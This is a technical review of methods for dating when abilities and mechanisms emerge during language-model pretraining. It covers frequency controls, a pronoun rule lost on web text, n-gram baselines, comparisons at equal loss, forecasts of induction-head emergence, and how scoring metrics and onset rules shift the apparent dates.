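Held-out words and frames (sentence templates) test whether an ability extends beyond phrases in the training text. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, divided BLiMP items by whether a key phrase appeared in that text. For each pair, they identified the shortest phrase containing the grammatical contrast, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches", and searched for either version. In five of the six sets that suited the method, models reached 80% accuracy 100 to 900 steps earlier on items with a phrase found in the training text than on the others.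 The sixth showed no lag. The runs lasted only 2,000 steps, so using familiar phrases to date generalisation could give a badly wrong answer.

Muckatira and colleagues compared these lags with those from 1,000 random divisions of the same sizes, which rarely produced lags as long. But random divisions don't control for word frequency. Phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words, which may account for part of the lag.

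Surface token statistics are a reason to match test items on frequency and length. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) tests knowledge of verb meanings with sentences of 10 to 30 tokens. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the verb, and the method draws words from comparable frequency ranges. BLiMP's set on intransitive verbs lacks this matching. It contrasts the acceptable "Robert has saluted" with the unacceptable "Robert has gone to". Over the part that differs, bigram perplexity is 5,112 for the good sentence and 84 for the bad one, mostly because "gone to" is a common phrase. The grammar doesn't require such an unequal pair, and Manna and colleagues exclude the set.

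Researchers can't always match words on frequency. Words like "irritating" are rarer after "is" than words like "about" because of what they mean and how people use them, so removing the difference would change the test. Researchers can instead keep the difference and treat the pair as a conflict item.

### A pronoun rule that rose and fell

*Natural Ungrokking* combines several of these controls. The researchers trained transformers with 11.5 million parameters for 4,400 steps, some on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and others on filtered web text. The main rule they studied is that a pronoun matches the gender of the name before it. "Sue cried because" is a conflict item because the model should prefer "she", but "he" is more common overall. "Tom cried because" is an agree item because the correct pronoun, "he", is also the more common one.

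In the web run that the study highlights, accuracy on held-out conflict items reached 0.94 by step 925 and was near zero by step 3,500. The mix of training text did not change during the run, and the collapse was not visible in the loss curve. Accuracy rose and fell similarly with the other two seeds, ending at 0.17 for both. The rule survived in all nine TinyStories runs (three seeds at each of three data budgets) but in none of the nine web runs.

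These results are less clear-cut than the headline numbers. This rule had only 12 held-out conflict items, so each one changes accuracy by about eight percentage points. The study's preset classifier labelled only one of the nine web runs "displaced", its term for a rule that a model learns and then loses. It labelled six "unstable" because their accuracy was still changing by at least 0.2 near the end, and two "never" because they did not reach the threshold for learning the rule.

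At the end of the highlighted run, the model still scored 1.00 on agree items, so it could still continue such sentences with a suitable pronoun. The researchers conclude that a strengthening preference for "he" had displaced the rule. They tracked this competition by subtracting the log-probability of "he" from that of "she" and averaging this margin over separate prompts containing girls' names. In two seeds, the margin fell below zero at steps 2,800 and 2,900, and accuracy collapsed at steps 2,800 and 3,000. In the third seed, the margin never reached the 0.5 nats that the study required for a valid reading.

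The close timing is less informative than it looks, because a conflict item counts as correct exactly when this margin is positive. But the second set of prompts shows that the collapse was not limited to the 12 test items.

The rise is harder to interpret than the fall, because a model that temporarily favored "she" after every name would also score well on conflict items, but badly on agree items. The agree score was still climbing while the conflict score collapsed. The study's validity rule covers the agree score's final value and its drop from its peak, so a low agree score at step 925 would not have disqualified the run.

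The researchers also tried to read the name's gender from the network's internal activity at the point of prediction. On web text, they were right only 50 to 64% of the time (chance is 50%) while the models were supposedly using the rule, compared with about 94% on TinyStories. The method can miss weak signals, but the result leaves some doubt about whether the web models ever had a gender rule.

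Tests on public models provide better evidence on this point. The researchers ran the same items on checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-1B. The rule appeared early in every model, then collapsed only in the Pythia models below 410 million parameters, and the smallest fell furthest. Agree scores in those models stayed at or near the maximum throughout, so a temporary preference for "she" can't explain their early success. The severity of the collapse followed the order of model sizes that the researchers predicted, but a more exact prediction about the smallest model failed by 0.008.

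Two further controls tested other explanations for the collapse. The web runs used different optimiser settings from the TinyStories runs, including lower learning rates. TinyStories training with the web settings still ended at 0.927, so the settings alone don't destroy the rule. On web text, items with nouns instead of names also ended below the survival threshold, so the models had not just forgotten particular names.

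### What the n-gram baseline showed

The researchers also built 2-gram and 5-gram models from each condition's exact token stream and scored them on the same items. They registered a rule for interpreting the results before reading any output. The n-gram models had to meet the same validity condition as the networks, so a model that failed the agree items could not count as reproducing the pattern, however well it did on the conflict items.

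| Training text | 2-gram, conflict / agree | 5-gram, conflict / agree |
|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.00 / 0.33 |
| Web text | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.50 / 0.00 |

The 5-gram model got every conflict item right on TinyStories, but its agree score shows that it mostly favoured "she" in these frames, whatever the name. Conflict items alone would have made it look as if it had learned the rule perfectly. In this corpus, 5-gram counts conflict with the rule on "Tom cried because", so researchers should check which answer the counts favour before they label their items. The TinyStories networks passed both conditions, which 5-gram counts can't explain.

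On web text, neither n-gram model scored above 0.50 on conflict items, so n-gram counts don't explain the network's peak of 0.94. However, the 2-gram model's scores of 0.00 and 1.00 match the highlighted network's final scores, after the collapse. The researchers counted n-grams over whole runs rather than up to each checkpoint, so the baseline has no curve to compare with the network's rise and fall.

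*Natural Ungrokking* also draws a conclusion that the baseline doesn't support. It cites the perfect conflict score on TinyStories as evidence that surface evidence for the rule was available throughout training, which would mean that the network lost the rule because of how it learns and not because of the data. But the networks lost the rule on web text, where the 5-gram model scored 0.50 on conflict items and failed every agree item.

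### Editing the evidence

TinyStories and web text differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show that the frequency of the evidence determines whether a rule survives. The researchers therefore edited TinyStories, changing "she" to "he" after girls' names at three rates and leaving everything else the same. The average final margin fell from 3.68 nats without edits to 0.27 with 43.7% of the pronouns changed, −0.38 with 64.5%, and −2.99 with all of them. All three seeds lost the rule at the highest rate, and none met the criterion for losing it at the lowest. The middle rate also damaged an unrelated rule in two of three seeds, so its result did not count under the study's own conditions.

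The 5-gram model showed a similar decline on conflict items, from 1.00 to 0.17, 0.08 and 0.00, so counting would also produce a graded response to the edits. The 5-gram model and the networks differ most at the lowest rate, where the 5-gram model had mostly switched to "he" and the networks still slightly preferred "she" on average.

A second experiment edited the choice between "a" and "an". The researchers changed "an" to "a" before words starting with a vowel, at five rates, with three seeds each:

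| Share of "an" changed to "a" | Cases of "an" for each case of "a" | Mean final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.4 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 67% | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 75% | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.00 |

Accuracy on pronouns, negation and irregular past tenses stayed within 0.05 of its original level. Since nothing else about the corpus changed, this is strong evidence that the frequency of the relevant examples controlled what the network learned. It doesn't show that the network learned more than counts. On unedited TinyStories, the 5-gram model, which uses only counts, scored 1.00 on both conflict and agree items for "a" and "an", and it did the same for seven of the study's twelve groups of test items.

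Two of the five predictions for this experiment failed. The researchers expected the rule to survive when half the cases were changed, with at least two seeds at 0.8 or above, but the three seeds scored 0.76, 0.69 and 0.55. They also expected the agree items to fail at the highest rate, but these stayed at 0.94 or above in every run.

### Failed restoration and the missing boundary

The researchers then tried to restore the pronoun rule on web text by adding passages in which "she" followed girls' names and "he" followed boys' names. They used four doses, up to three times the density of evidence in TinyStories. No seed recovered the rule while keeping its agree score intact at any dose. The average margin was slightly positive (0.16 nats) at the dose that matched TinyStories' density, but negative again at the triple dose.

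About a third of the added evidence came after the collapse, so they repeated the experiment with all of it in the first 2,400 steps. This also failed in all three seeds. One seed reached 1.00 on conflict items while the evidence was being added, but fell back to 0.66 afterward.

*Natural Ungrokking* concludes that rules are easier to destroy than to restore, but its two experiments differed in more than the direction of the change. The destructive edit changed the evidence for the names used in the test, while the restoring passages deliberately used other names so that a model could not pass by memorising the passages. Only restoration therefore required the model to generalise to new names. The experiments also used different corpora. The failure to restore the rule is real, but these differences may explain part of the asymmetry.

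The attempt to predict which rules would survive also failed. The theory was that a rule survives when the evidence for it outweighs the evidence for the competing pattern. Within each web condition, rules with a higher ratio of supporting to competing evidence should have ended with higher accuracy. The rank correlation between this ratio and accuracy was 0.80 in one condition and −0.50 in the other two, with only three or four rules in each. The gender rules should also have had the lowest ratios, but the rules for "a"/"an" and negation had lower ones.

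The counting program was part of the problem. It recognised only names that were single tokens, and the web vocabulary split the girls' names into several tokens, so it found none of them. A simpler bigram count did put the two gender rules lowest, at 0.46 and 0.50, but the researchers chose this count after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new runs.

### When a mechanism is learned from the statistics

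One possible objection to controlling for token statistics is that mechanisms are probably learned from them. Induction heads support this objection. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) varied the share of training passages that contained a repeated bigram. Induction heads became stronger as the share rose, and none formed when it was 30%. In artificial data, formation depended on how often bigrams repeated and how reliably the same token followed. Removing repeated bigrams from the training text to rule out bigram statistics as an explanation would therefore also prevent induction heads from forming.

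Some mechanisms compute token statistics from the context. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences that each had their own random table of bigram probabilities. Counts from earlier sequences were no help, so the models had to infer each table from the current sequence. They first predicted from the frequencies of single tokens in the sequence, then switched abruptly to bigram counts, using a two-layer circuit much like an induction head. A claim that this circuit emerged is compatible with the model predicting from bigram counts, but not with its having stored those counts in its weights during training.

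Removing a simpler statistic can also change when the mechanism emerges. When Edelman and colleagues altered the sequences so that single-token frequencies were useless, the models reached the bigram solution sooner.

Excluding surface statistics from the test is therefore usually better than excluding them from the training data. The random-token test for induction heads excludes them in this way.

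Conflict items can still be too strict a test, because a model passes them only if the mechanism outweighs the surface cue. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) trained several copies of BERT with different verb frequencies. The results are consistent with a model that generally applies the agreement rule but has difficulty overriding strong preferences from training. Such a model could have the mechanism and still fail the conflict items.

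Comparing margins can reveal an effect of the name that accuracy misses. Suppose word frequency favours "he" by 2 nats, and the gender of a name shifts the prediction by 1.5 nats towards the matching pronoun. The margin for "she" is then −0.5 after "Sue" and −3.5 after "Tom". The model answers "he" both times, so it scores 0% on conflict items and 100% on agree items, as it would if it ignored the name. The 3-nat difference between the margins shows that the name affects the prediction. To attribute that difference to a rule about gender, researchers still need to test names that never occurred in those phrases in the training text, because stored counts could produce the same difference for names that did.

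## A general fall in the loss

General improvement in the model can explain a rise in almost any score, because most scores depend on the model's overall quality. It therefore applies more widely than counts of words and phrases, which can explain a rise only on tests where such counts help.

Early in training, the loss can fall by several nats within a few thousand steps. Over those steps, the model gets better at spelling, punctuation and grammar, its attention becomes less evenly spread, and probes can recover more properties from its residual stream. A researcher who measures one attention head and one ability during this period will probably find that both measures rise, even if the head has nothing to do with the ability.

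### Two unrelated curves that rise together

Suppose a researcher saves eight checkpoints around a steep fall in the loss and measures both how strongly one head attends to repeated tokens and how often the model closes brackets correctly. Suppose also that the head plays no part in closing brackets.

| Checkpoint | Loss | Head's score | Bracket accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
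| 2 | 6.9 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 3.8 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 3.7 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.997, but nearly all of it comes from the gap between the checkpoints before the fall and those after it. The correlation is −0.5 among the first three checkpoints and also among the last three.

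A common remedy for shared trends is to correlate the changes from one checkpoint to the next. Here the correlation is still 0.99, because most of the change in both quantities happened in the same three intervals. Saving eighty checkpoints wouldn't help much either. The curves would be more detailed, but each would still contain only one rise, leaving a single coincidence to explain.

### Abilities that follow the loss

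*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that a model's abilities track its loss. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on one mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on twelve sets of tasks. When they plotted scores against loss, the points for models of different sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly scored about the same if they had reached the same loss.

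On eight of the twelve sets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and maths word problems in each language, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, the turning point remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer. They therefore proposed calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

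If the loss predicts when a score will leave chance level, a rise at that point is poor evidence for any particular mechanism. But the threshold doesn't explain the rise, because an average loss of 2.2 doesn't by itself make a model able to solve word problems. Du and colleagues suggest that the four sets are harder than the rest, and that a model may already fit one pattern, such as addition, while it still fits the whole corpus poorly. A mechanism that always formed at about the same stage of learning would produce the same threshold.

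In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested where the relation holds. They used over 6,000 checkpoints to fit curves relating the loss on general text to the loss on correct answers to test questions, changing one part of training at a time. Changing the training data shifted the curve substantially. Replacing a transformer with Mamba shifted it only slightly, and the model's size, context length and optimiser settings made little or no difference. The fitted curves were sometimes less accurate for models with a high loss, which are mostly from early in training, the period that many emergence claims concern.

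Performance on individual tasks improves less regularly than average performance across tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, performance jumped, got worse, changed direction, was too noisy or showed no trend. The results also depended on the text used to measure the loss. On a set of conversational questions, models trained on one web corpus seemed better than models trained on another at the same loss, but the order reversed when the researchers measured the loss on computer code.

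Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, assume that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities as long as the pretraining data stays fixed. There are exceptions even then. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), some models that differ only in weight decay reach a similar loss but perform differently on later tasks. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports that, of two architectures, the one with the slightly lower training loss did worse on tasks.

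The relation also stops holding when training continues past next-token prediction. Developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed pretraining loss as a common measure of progress across AI companies, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) replied that this measure leaves out the reinforcement learning stage. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Pretraining loss therefore can't control for general improvement when someone claims that a mechanism formed during reinforcement learning. General improvement is still a possible explanation, but researchers need another way to measure it.

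### Comparing models at equal loss

A direct control is to compare models that have the same loss. This is nearly impossible within one run, because the loss passes each value about once. The researcher needs at least two runs that reach the same loss at different steps, perhaps because they differ in size or because one lacks the proposed mechanism. Both runs need the same training data and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and the researcher should measure both losses on the same text.

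If two models have the same loss but only one can copy, their overall quality, as far as the loss measures it, doesn't explain the difference. If both can copy, the result is consistent with either general improvement or a mechanism that formed at the same loss in both runs.

Two different models can have the same average loss on the same data, as *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026) notes. For example, a mechanism that improves the prediction of one token in a hundred by 3 nats lowers the average loss by only 0.03 nats. A model without the mechanism can make up the difference by doing 0.03 nats better on all the other tokens. A researcher who counts losses within 0.05 nats as equal could match these two models without noticing that one lacks the mechanism.

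### Unrelated tasks as comparison curves

Researchers can also plot scores on several unrelated tasks alongside the main one. If the scores on 6 of 20 unrelated tasks turn upwards in the same window as the copying score, then the heads forming in that window is only weak evidence that they cause copying. The comparison tasks need to be about as hard as the main one. Most of the tasks that Du and colleagues used improved from the start while the hard ones stayed at chance, so an easy comparison task would turn upwards earlier simply because it is easy.

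In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues used comparison curves to study abilities that appear and disappear during training. One of their tests gives a model several worked sums whose correct answers are 1, 2 and 3, and then a sum whose answer is 8. A model that continues the sequence answers 4. OLMo3 32B, which has published checkpoints, scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its loss fell gradually throughout, and its scores on ten ordinary question sets changed smoothly.

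A gradual fall in the loss can't explain a score that collapses and then recovers. The smooth scores on the ordinary tasks also make general noise in the testing an unlikely cause. However, those tasks are an imperfect comparison, because the sums have two competing answers and most ordinary questions don't. A small shift in the balance between the two answers could change most of the responses to the sums at once. Wen and colleagues attribute the swings to competing circuits. The scores on the ordinary tasks support their view that something specific changed, but don't show that it was a circuit.

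### Splitting the loss by token type

A fall in the average loss may come mostly from a small share of the tokens. Suppose 10% of the tokens in a text repeat something from earlier in it. The loss on these tokens falls by 2 nats, and the loss on all the others falls by 0.1. The average then falls by 0.29 nats, and about 69% of that comes from the repeated tokens. On an ordinary loss curve, this would look like general improvement.

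Splitting the loss into these two groups shows the difference, for the same reason that first-time names work as a negative control for repeated ones. Even if the loss falls mainly for repeated tokens, another mechanism that helps predict them could be responsible. Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score splits the loss by position instead, so it is less specific to induction and changes with any better use of earlier text.

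The two groups should start with a similar loss. Repeated tokens are often names, which are rare and hard to predict, so the model has more room to improve on them.

### Which signal comes first

If a mechanism leads to an ability, its formation may predict the ability earlier than the loss does. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this with induction, using the previous-token head, which an induction head depends on, as the signal. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings but different seeds, and publicly recorded predictions before each experiment.

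The models learned an artificial language in which each token's probabilities depended on the token before it, and stretches of text repeated at varying distances. With a fixed distance, a model could have copied from a fixed number of positions back without using induction, and Howe's first design allowed this shortcut until a trial run exposed it. Induction counted as having emerged when the model's advantage from copying was at least 2 nats in two consecutive evaluations. The alarm for the previous-token head was triggered when a first-layer head scored at least 0.10 for attending to the previous token.

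Using 30 runs avoids the problem with the bracket example. Two curves that rise in every run will correlate within each run, but that doesn't mean they rise early in the same runs.

Induction emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe compared the alarm with a rule based on the loss, choosing the threshold that worked best in hindsight:

| Alarm | Rank correlation with the time of emergence | Median notice |
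|---|---|---|
| Previous-token score reaches 0.10 | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Loss falls to 2.077 | 0.977 | 50 steps |

Both rules put the runs in almost the same order, but the loss rule mostly detected the change while it was happening, and in at least one run it triggered 25 steps too late. Howe had planned to compare the rules on rank correlation alone, so the head had no advantage by the registered measure. The head rule gave much earlier warning, but Howe made warning time a required part of the comparison only after this result. Howe also reports only the best loss threshold, so we can't tell how well a higher threshold, which the loss would cross earlier, would have ordered the runs.

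The models began to copy slightly before the main jump, and the timing of this early improvement was unrelated to when induction emerged (rank correlation −0.03). This also counts against the idea that some seeds were simply faster at everything.

### Runs in which induction cannot form

An alarm that goes off early in every successful run could still be useless, because it might also go off in runs where the ability never develops. Ordinary training rarely produces runs where induction never develops, so Howe created manufactured negatives, training runs designed so that the mechanism can't form. Ten of these runs used the same language without any repetition, and five used models with only one layer.

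None of the fifteen runs produced a false alarm. Howe had predicted false alarms in the ten runs without repetition, expecting previous-token heads to form there anyway, but scores in those runs never passed 0.061. In this language the current token was enough to predict the next one, so without repetition the previous token was no help. These ten runs were therefore an easy test. They are also a small sample. If the true rate of false alarms were 26%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in ten runs.

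Howe then tested whether the previous-token alarm could go off without induction, using a language in which the previous token helped to predict the next one even without repetition. Two earlier designs had failed, one because the models couldn't learn the language and the other because it delayed induction beyond the end of training. In the final version, Howe trained ten models that couldn't form induction. The alarm went off in all ten, between steps 650 and 4,400, because the previous-token head had formed for a use other than induction.

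A combined alarm, whose rule Howe had fixed in advance, worked better. It went off only when the previous-token score and an early improvement in copying passed their thresholds at the same evaluation. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten other runs on the same language, where induction could form, the alarms came in the same order as the emergence times, a median of 1,900 steps earlier. The copying signal alone was unreliable, giving temporary false alarms in two of those ten runs.

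The trap result matters for emergence claims as well as for forecasts. Across the 30 runs in the original language, the previous-token head was an almost perfect predictor of when induction would emerge. Only the blocked runs, in a different language, showed that the head can form without induction following.

### Tests on new configurations

Howe first used 15 of the original seeds to forecast that induction would emerge 825 to 1,125 steps after the previous-token alarm. It did so in all 15 other seeds. Howe then fixed the rule and applied it once to each of two new configurations. Induction emerged within the interval in 10 of 10 runs of a wider model with less repetition in its data, and in 9 of 10 runs with a new table of token probabilities. Each test also included three manufactured negatives, none of which raised an alarm.

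Forecasting emergence a fixed number of steps after the alarm worked only when training kept roughly the same pace. Halving the learning rate multiplied the gap between alarm and emergence by 2.27, and halving the batch size multiplied it by 2.35. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm typically came 84% of the way to emergence. The revised forecast put emergence at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm, and emergence fell within that range in all five runs at a new learning rate.

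The revised test was easier to pass. An alarm at step 5,500 gives a range from 6,105 to 7,480, more than four times as wide as the original interval. The constant proportion also doesn't show that one milestone causes the other. If a lower learning rate slows all learning, it will delay every milestone by about the same factor, including milestones that have no effect on one another. The evidence that the previous-token head helps produce induction comes mainly from how the circuit works, and the timing adds only modest support.

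Other predictions failed too. In the public Pythia models, the previous-token head gave earlier warning than Howe expected, but so did the loss. All five versions of Pythia that Howe examined acquired induction at about 2.1 billion tokens, so they couldn't show whether the alarm tracks differences between seeds. Howe also studied 466 grokking runs, where one probe seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. The probe failed its confirmation test, partly because it had mostly been detecting Howe's own changes to the training.

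The successful forecasts all concern one ability in small models, and researchers already knew which attention head forms before it. For most abilities, nobody has identified such a precursor.

### When holding the loss fixed removes the effect

Whether to hold the loss fixed depends on how it is causally related to the mechanism. There are three main possibilities:

| Role of the loss | Causal arrangement | Suitable control |
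|---|---|---|
| Shares a common cause with the score | General improvement → lower loss; general improvement → higher score | Compare models at equal loss, or add unrelated tasks |
| Consequence of the mechanism | Mechanism → better predictions → lower loss | Split the loss, and match models only on tokens the mechanism doesn't affect |
| Mere clock | Progress of training → lower loss; progress of training → mechanism | Change the pace of training or the data, and check whether the onset stays at the same loss |

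If general improvement is the common cause, matching on loss is reasonable because loss is a proxy for that improvement. The proxy is imperfect, so a small difference in ability at equal loss may only reflect improvement that the loss does not measure.

When a lower loss is a consequence of the mechanism, matching models on loss removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure, a mistake called over-adjustment. Suppose one model can form induction heads and another can't. At step 3,000, the first has a loss of 3.0 and copies correctly 80% of the time, while the second has a loss of 3.2 and copies correctly 20% of the time. To match them, the researcher uses the first model's checkpoint from step 2,000, when its loss was also 3.2. Its induction heads were only partly formed then, and it copied correctly 45% of the time. Matching reduces the difference from 60 percentage points to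 25, even though the heads caused the full 60-point difference.

Training the second model until its loss reaches 3.0 creates a different problem. The second model still can't copy well, so it has to become better than the first at predicting other tokens. It may then do better on an unrelated grammar test, which would make it seem that the induction heads had harmed the first model's grammar.

Over-adjustment could be severe in Howe's 30 runs. In a typical run, the loss reached 2.077 within about 50 steps of induction emerging, so models compared at that loss would be at almost the same stage of induction. This would hide nearly all of the difference in timing between seeds. It is better to match models on the loss for tokens that don't repeat anything earlier in the text, and to report the comparison at equal steps as well. Matching on those tokens works only if the researcher knows which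 tokens the mechanism affects.

If the loss is only a clock, the loss falls and the mechanism forms as training proceeds, but neither the loss nor the improvement behind it produces the mechanism. Their relation can hold across many similar runs and fail once someone changes the conditions. Howe saw this in the grokking experiments with the overall size of a network's weights. In ordinary runs, weight size gave early warning of generalisation. When Howe held the weights at sizes where ordinary runs never generalised, networks could still generalise, but the rule based on weight size gave a median of zero steps' warning. A probe for the structure that the networks were learning still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps' warning.

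## Dates produced by the measuring instrument

A model can improve steadily while its measured score jumps, because some scoring methods make small gains look like a sudden one. The date of a jump also depends on the rule used to locate it on the curve, which checkpoints the developers saved, and the readout between the mechanism and the model's answers. Any of these may lead researchers to assign the wrong date to a real mechanism.

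### Exact match and partial credit

Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, and a model gets each token right independently with the same probability. The probability that the whole answer is right is then the per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power.

| Per-token accuracy | All ten tokens correct | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 0.65 | 0.01 | 3.5 |
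| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.85 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

As per-token accuracy climbs from 0.50 to 0.80, the exact-match score stays low, reaching only 0.11. It then rises to 0.60 as per-token accuracy climbs to 0.95. The number of wrong tokens falls in a straight line throughout.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used this argument against claims that language models suddenly gain abilities as they get bigger. They compared models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to successive checkpoints of one model. They acknowledge that tokens aren't independent and use the formula as an approximation.

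"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether the choice of metric can make gradual improvement look sudden, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. For answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size. When the same outputs were rescored by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or change to reach the right answer, the improvement looked smooth. But only four model sizes were available, too few to rule out a sharp change between two of them.

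A small test can also hide early progress. A model that answers 0.1% of questions correctly will score zero on about 90% of 100-question tests. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also looked at claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. More than 92% of the claimed cases appeared under one of two metrics, exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks if the correct option has the highest probability and nothing otherwise. This supports the paper's argument that the choice of metric can make an ability seem to emerge suddenly, but the support would be weaker if most BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics anyway.

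### Transitions that persist under continuous measures

The suddenness of these abilities is still contested, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In an early check, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) rescored three BIG-Bench tasks with metrics that give partial credit and found a jump under all of them. But a metric that gives partial credit can still be nonlinear, and Schaeffer and colleagues list one partial-credit metric, ROUGE-L-Sum, among those that can create a jump.

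A smooth metric can also measure the wrong thing. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 is off by 7,000, but its edit distance from the correct answer is only one token. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar problem with unscrambling words. Edit distance improved steadily with scale and then levelled off, while exact match jumped. Edit distance also barely separated easy questions from hard ones, so its smooth curve is weak evidence of when models learned to unscramble words.

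Du and colleagues compared checkpoints and found a turning point on exam questions at a loss of about 2.2, which also appeared under continuous measures. One of these was the Brier score, which sums the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, so lower is better. The Brier score did improve before the turning point, as a sceptic would predict.

However, a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. Picking one of four options at random with complete confidence gives an average score of 1.5, while giving every option 25% scores 0.75 (lower is better). The models did no better than 0.75 until their loss reached the threshold, so they probably improved early on by becoming less overconfident. The evidence for the turning point comes from only three long training runs, because the 28 smaller models that Du and colleagues trained separately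 stayed near chance on these questions.

Induction also changes abruptly under several measures. Aoyama and colleagues tracked four in a small GPT-2 model on repeated random text: how strongly its best head attended to the right token, how much a head raised that token's score, how often the model predicted the token (accuracy), and the token's average rank among all 50,257 candidates. All four jumped at around the same time, with accuracy slightly later than the rest. Accuracy doesn't change when the right token rises from last place to second. In a model trained with large batches, accuracy wrongly suggested that copying had never developed, although the average rank had improved suddenly.

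A continuous measure can still be nonlinear. The network computes attention weights by exponentiating scores and scaling the results to sum to one. Suppose a head chooses among 100 positions, and 99 of them have a score of 0. If the score of the right position rises steadily from 0 to 2, 4 and 6, its attention weight rises from 1% to 7%, 36% and 80%. The weight accelerates even though the match between query and key improves at a constant rate. Plotting the raw scores shows whether the head itself changed suddenly.

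### Onset rules

Researchers have several rules for turning a curve into a date, and the choice matters a great deal. Take an invented curve of a model's copying advantage, meaning how much lower its loss is on repeated tokens than on new ones, at checkpoints 200 steps apart:

| Step | 0–200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,600 | 1,800 | 2,000–3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
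| Advantage (nats) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The table below gives the onset under six rules. The last column gives the onset under each rule when a single faulty checkpoint at step 2,800 produces a reading of 9 nats.

| Rule | Onset | Onset with one late outlier |
|---|---|---|
| First reaches 0.5 nats | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First reaches 10% of the maximum | 800 | 1,200 |
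| First reaches half of the maximum | 1,400 | 2,800 |
| First reaches half of the final value | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Greatest acceleration | 1,000 | 2,600 |
| First knot of a three-part linear fit | About 910 | Between 2,600 and 2,800 |

Without the outlier, the dates range from 800 to 1,400. None of these dates is wrong, since some rules mark the start of the rise and others its middle, but it is a mistake to compare dates from different rules. A researcher who dates a mechanism by the 10% rule and a behaviour by the half-maximum rule would find that the mechanism came 600 steps before the behaviour, even if the two curves were identical.

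Aoyama and colleagues use the knot rule. They fit three connected straight lines to the curve, for the flat start, the rise and the plateau, and take the point where the first two meet as the date. This uses the whole curve, so the date doesn't depend on a single threshold. But the fit assumes that the curve has those three parts. With the outlier, the best fit uses two of the lines for the spike and one for everything before it.

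The half-maximum rule fails here because the outlier raises the threshold to 4.5 nats, which no other checkpoint reaches. Setting the threshold at half of the final value is safer here only because the faulty checkpoint wasn't the last one. That threshold also depends on how long training lasts. If this run had ended at step 1,400, the threshold would have been 1.3 nats and the onset would have been step 1,200.

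*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a late outlier in a public model, at step 116,000 of Pythia-1B. The researchers used the readouts of other checkpoints to turn the model's internal states from step 47,000 into predictions. The loss was 2.50 nats with the readout from step 102,000, 5.55 with the one from step 116,000, and 2.95 with the one from step 130,000.

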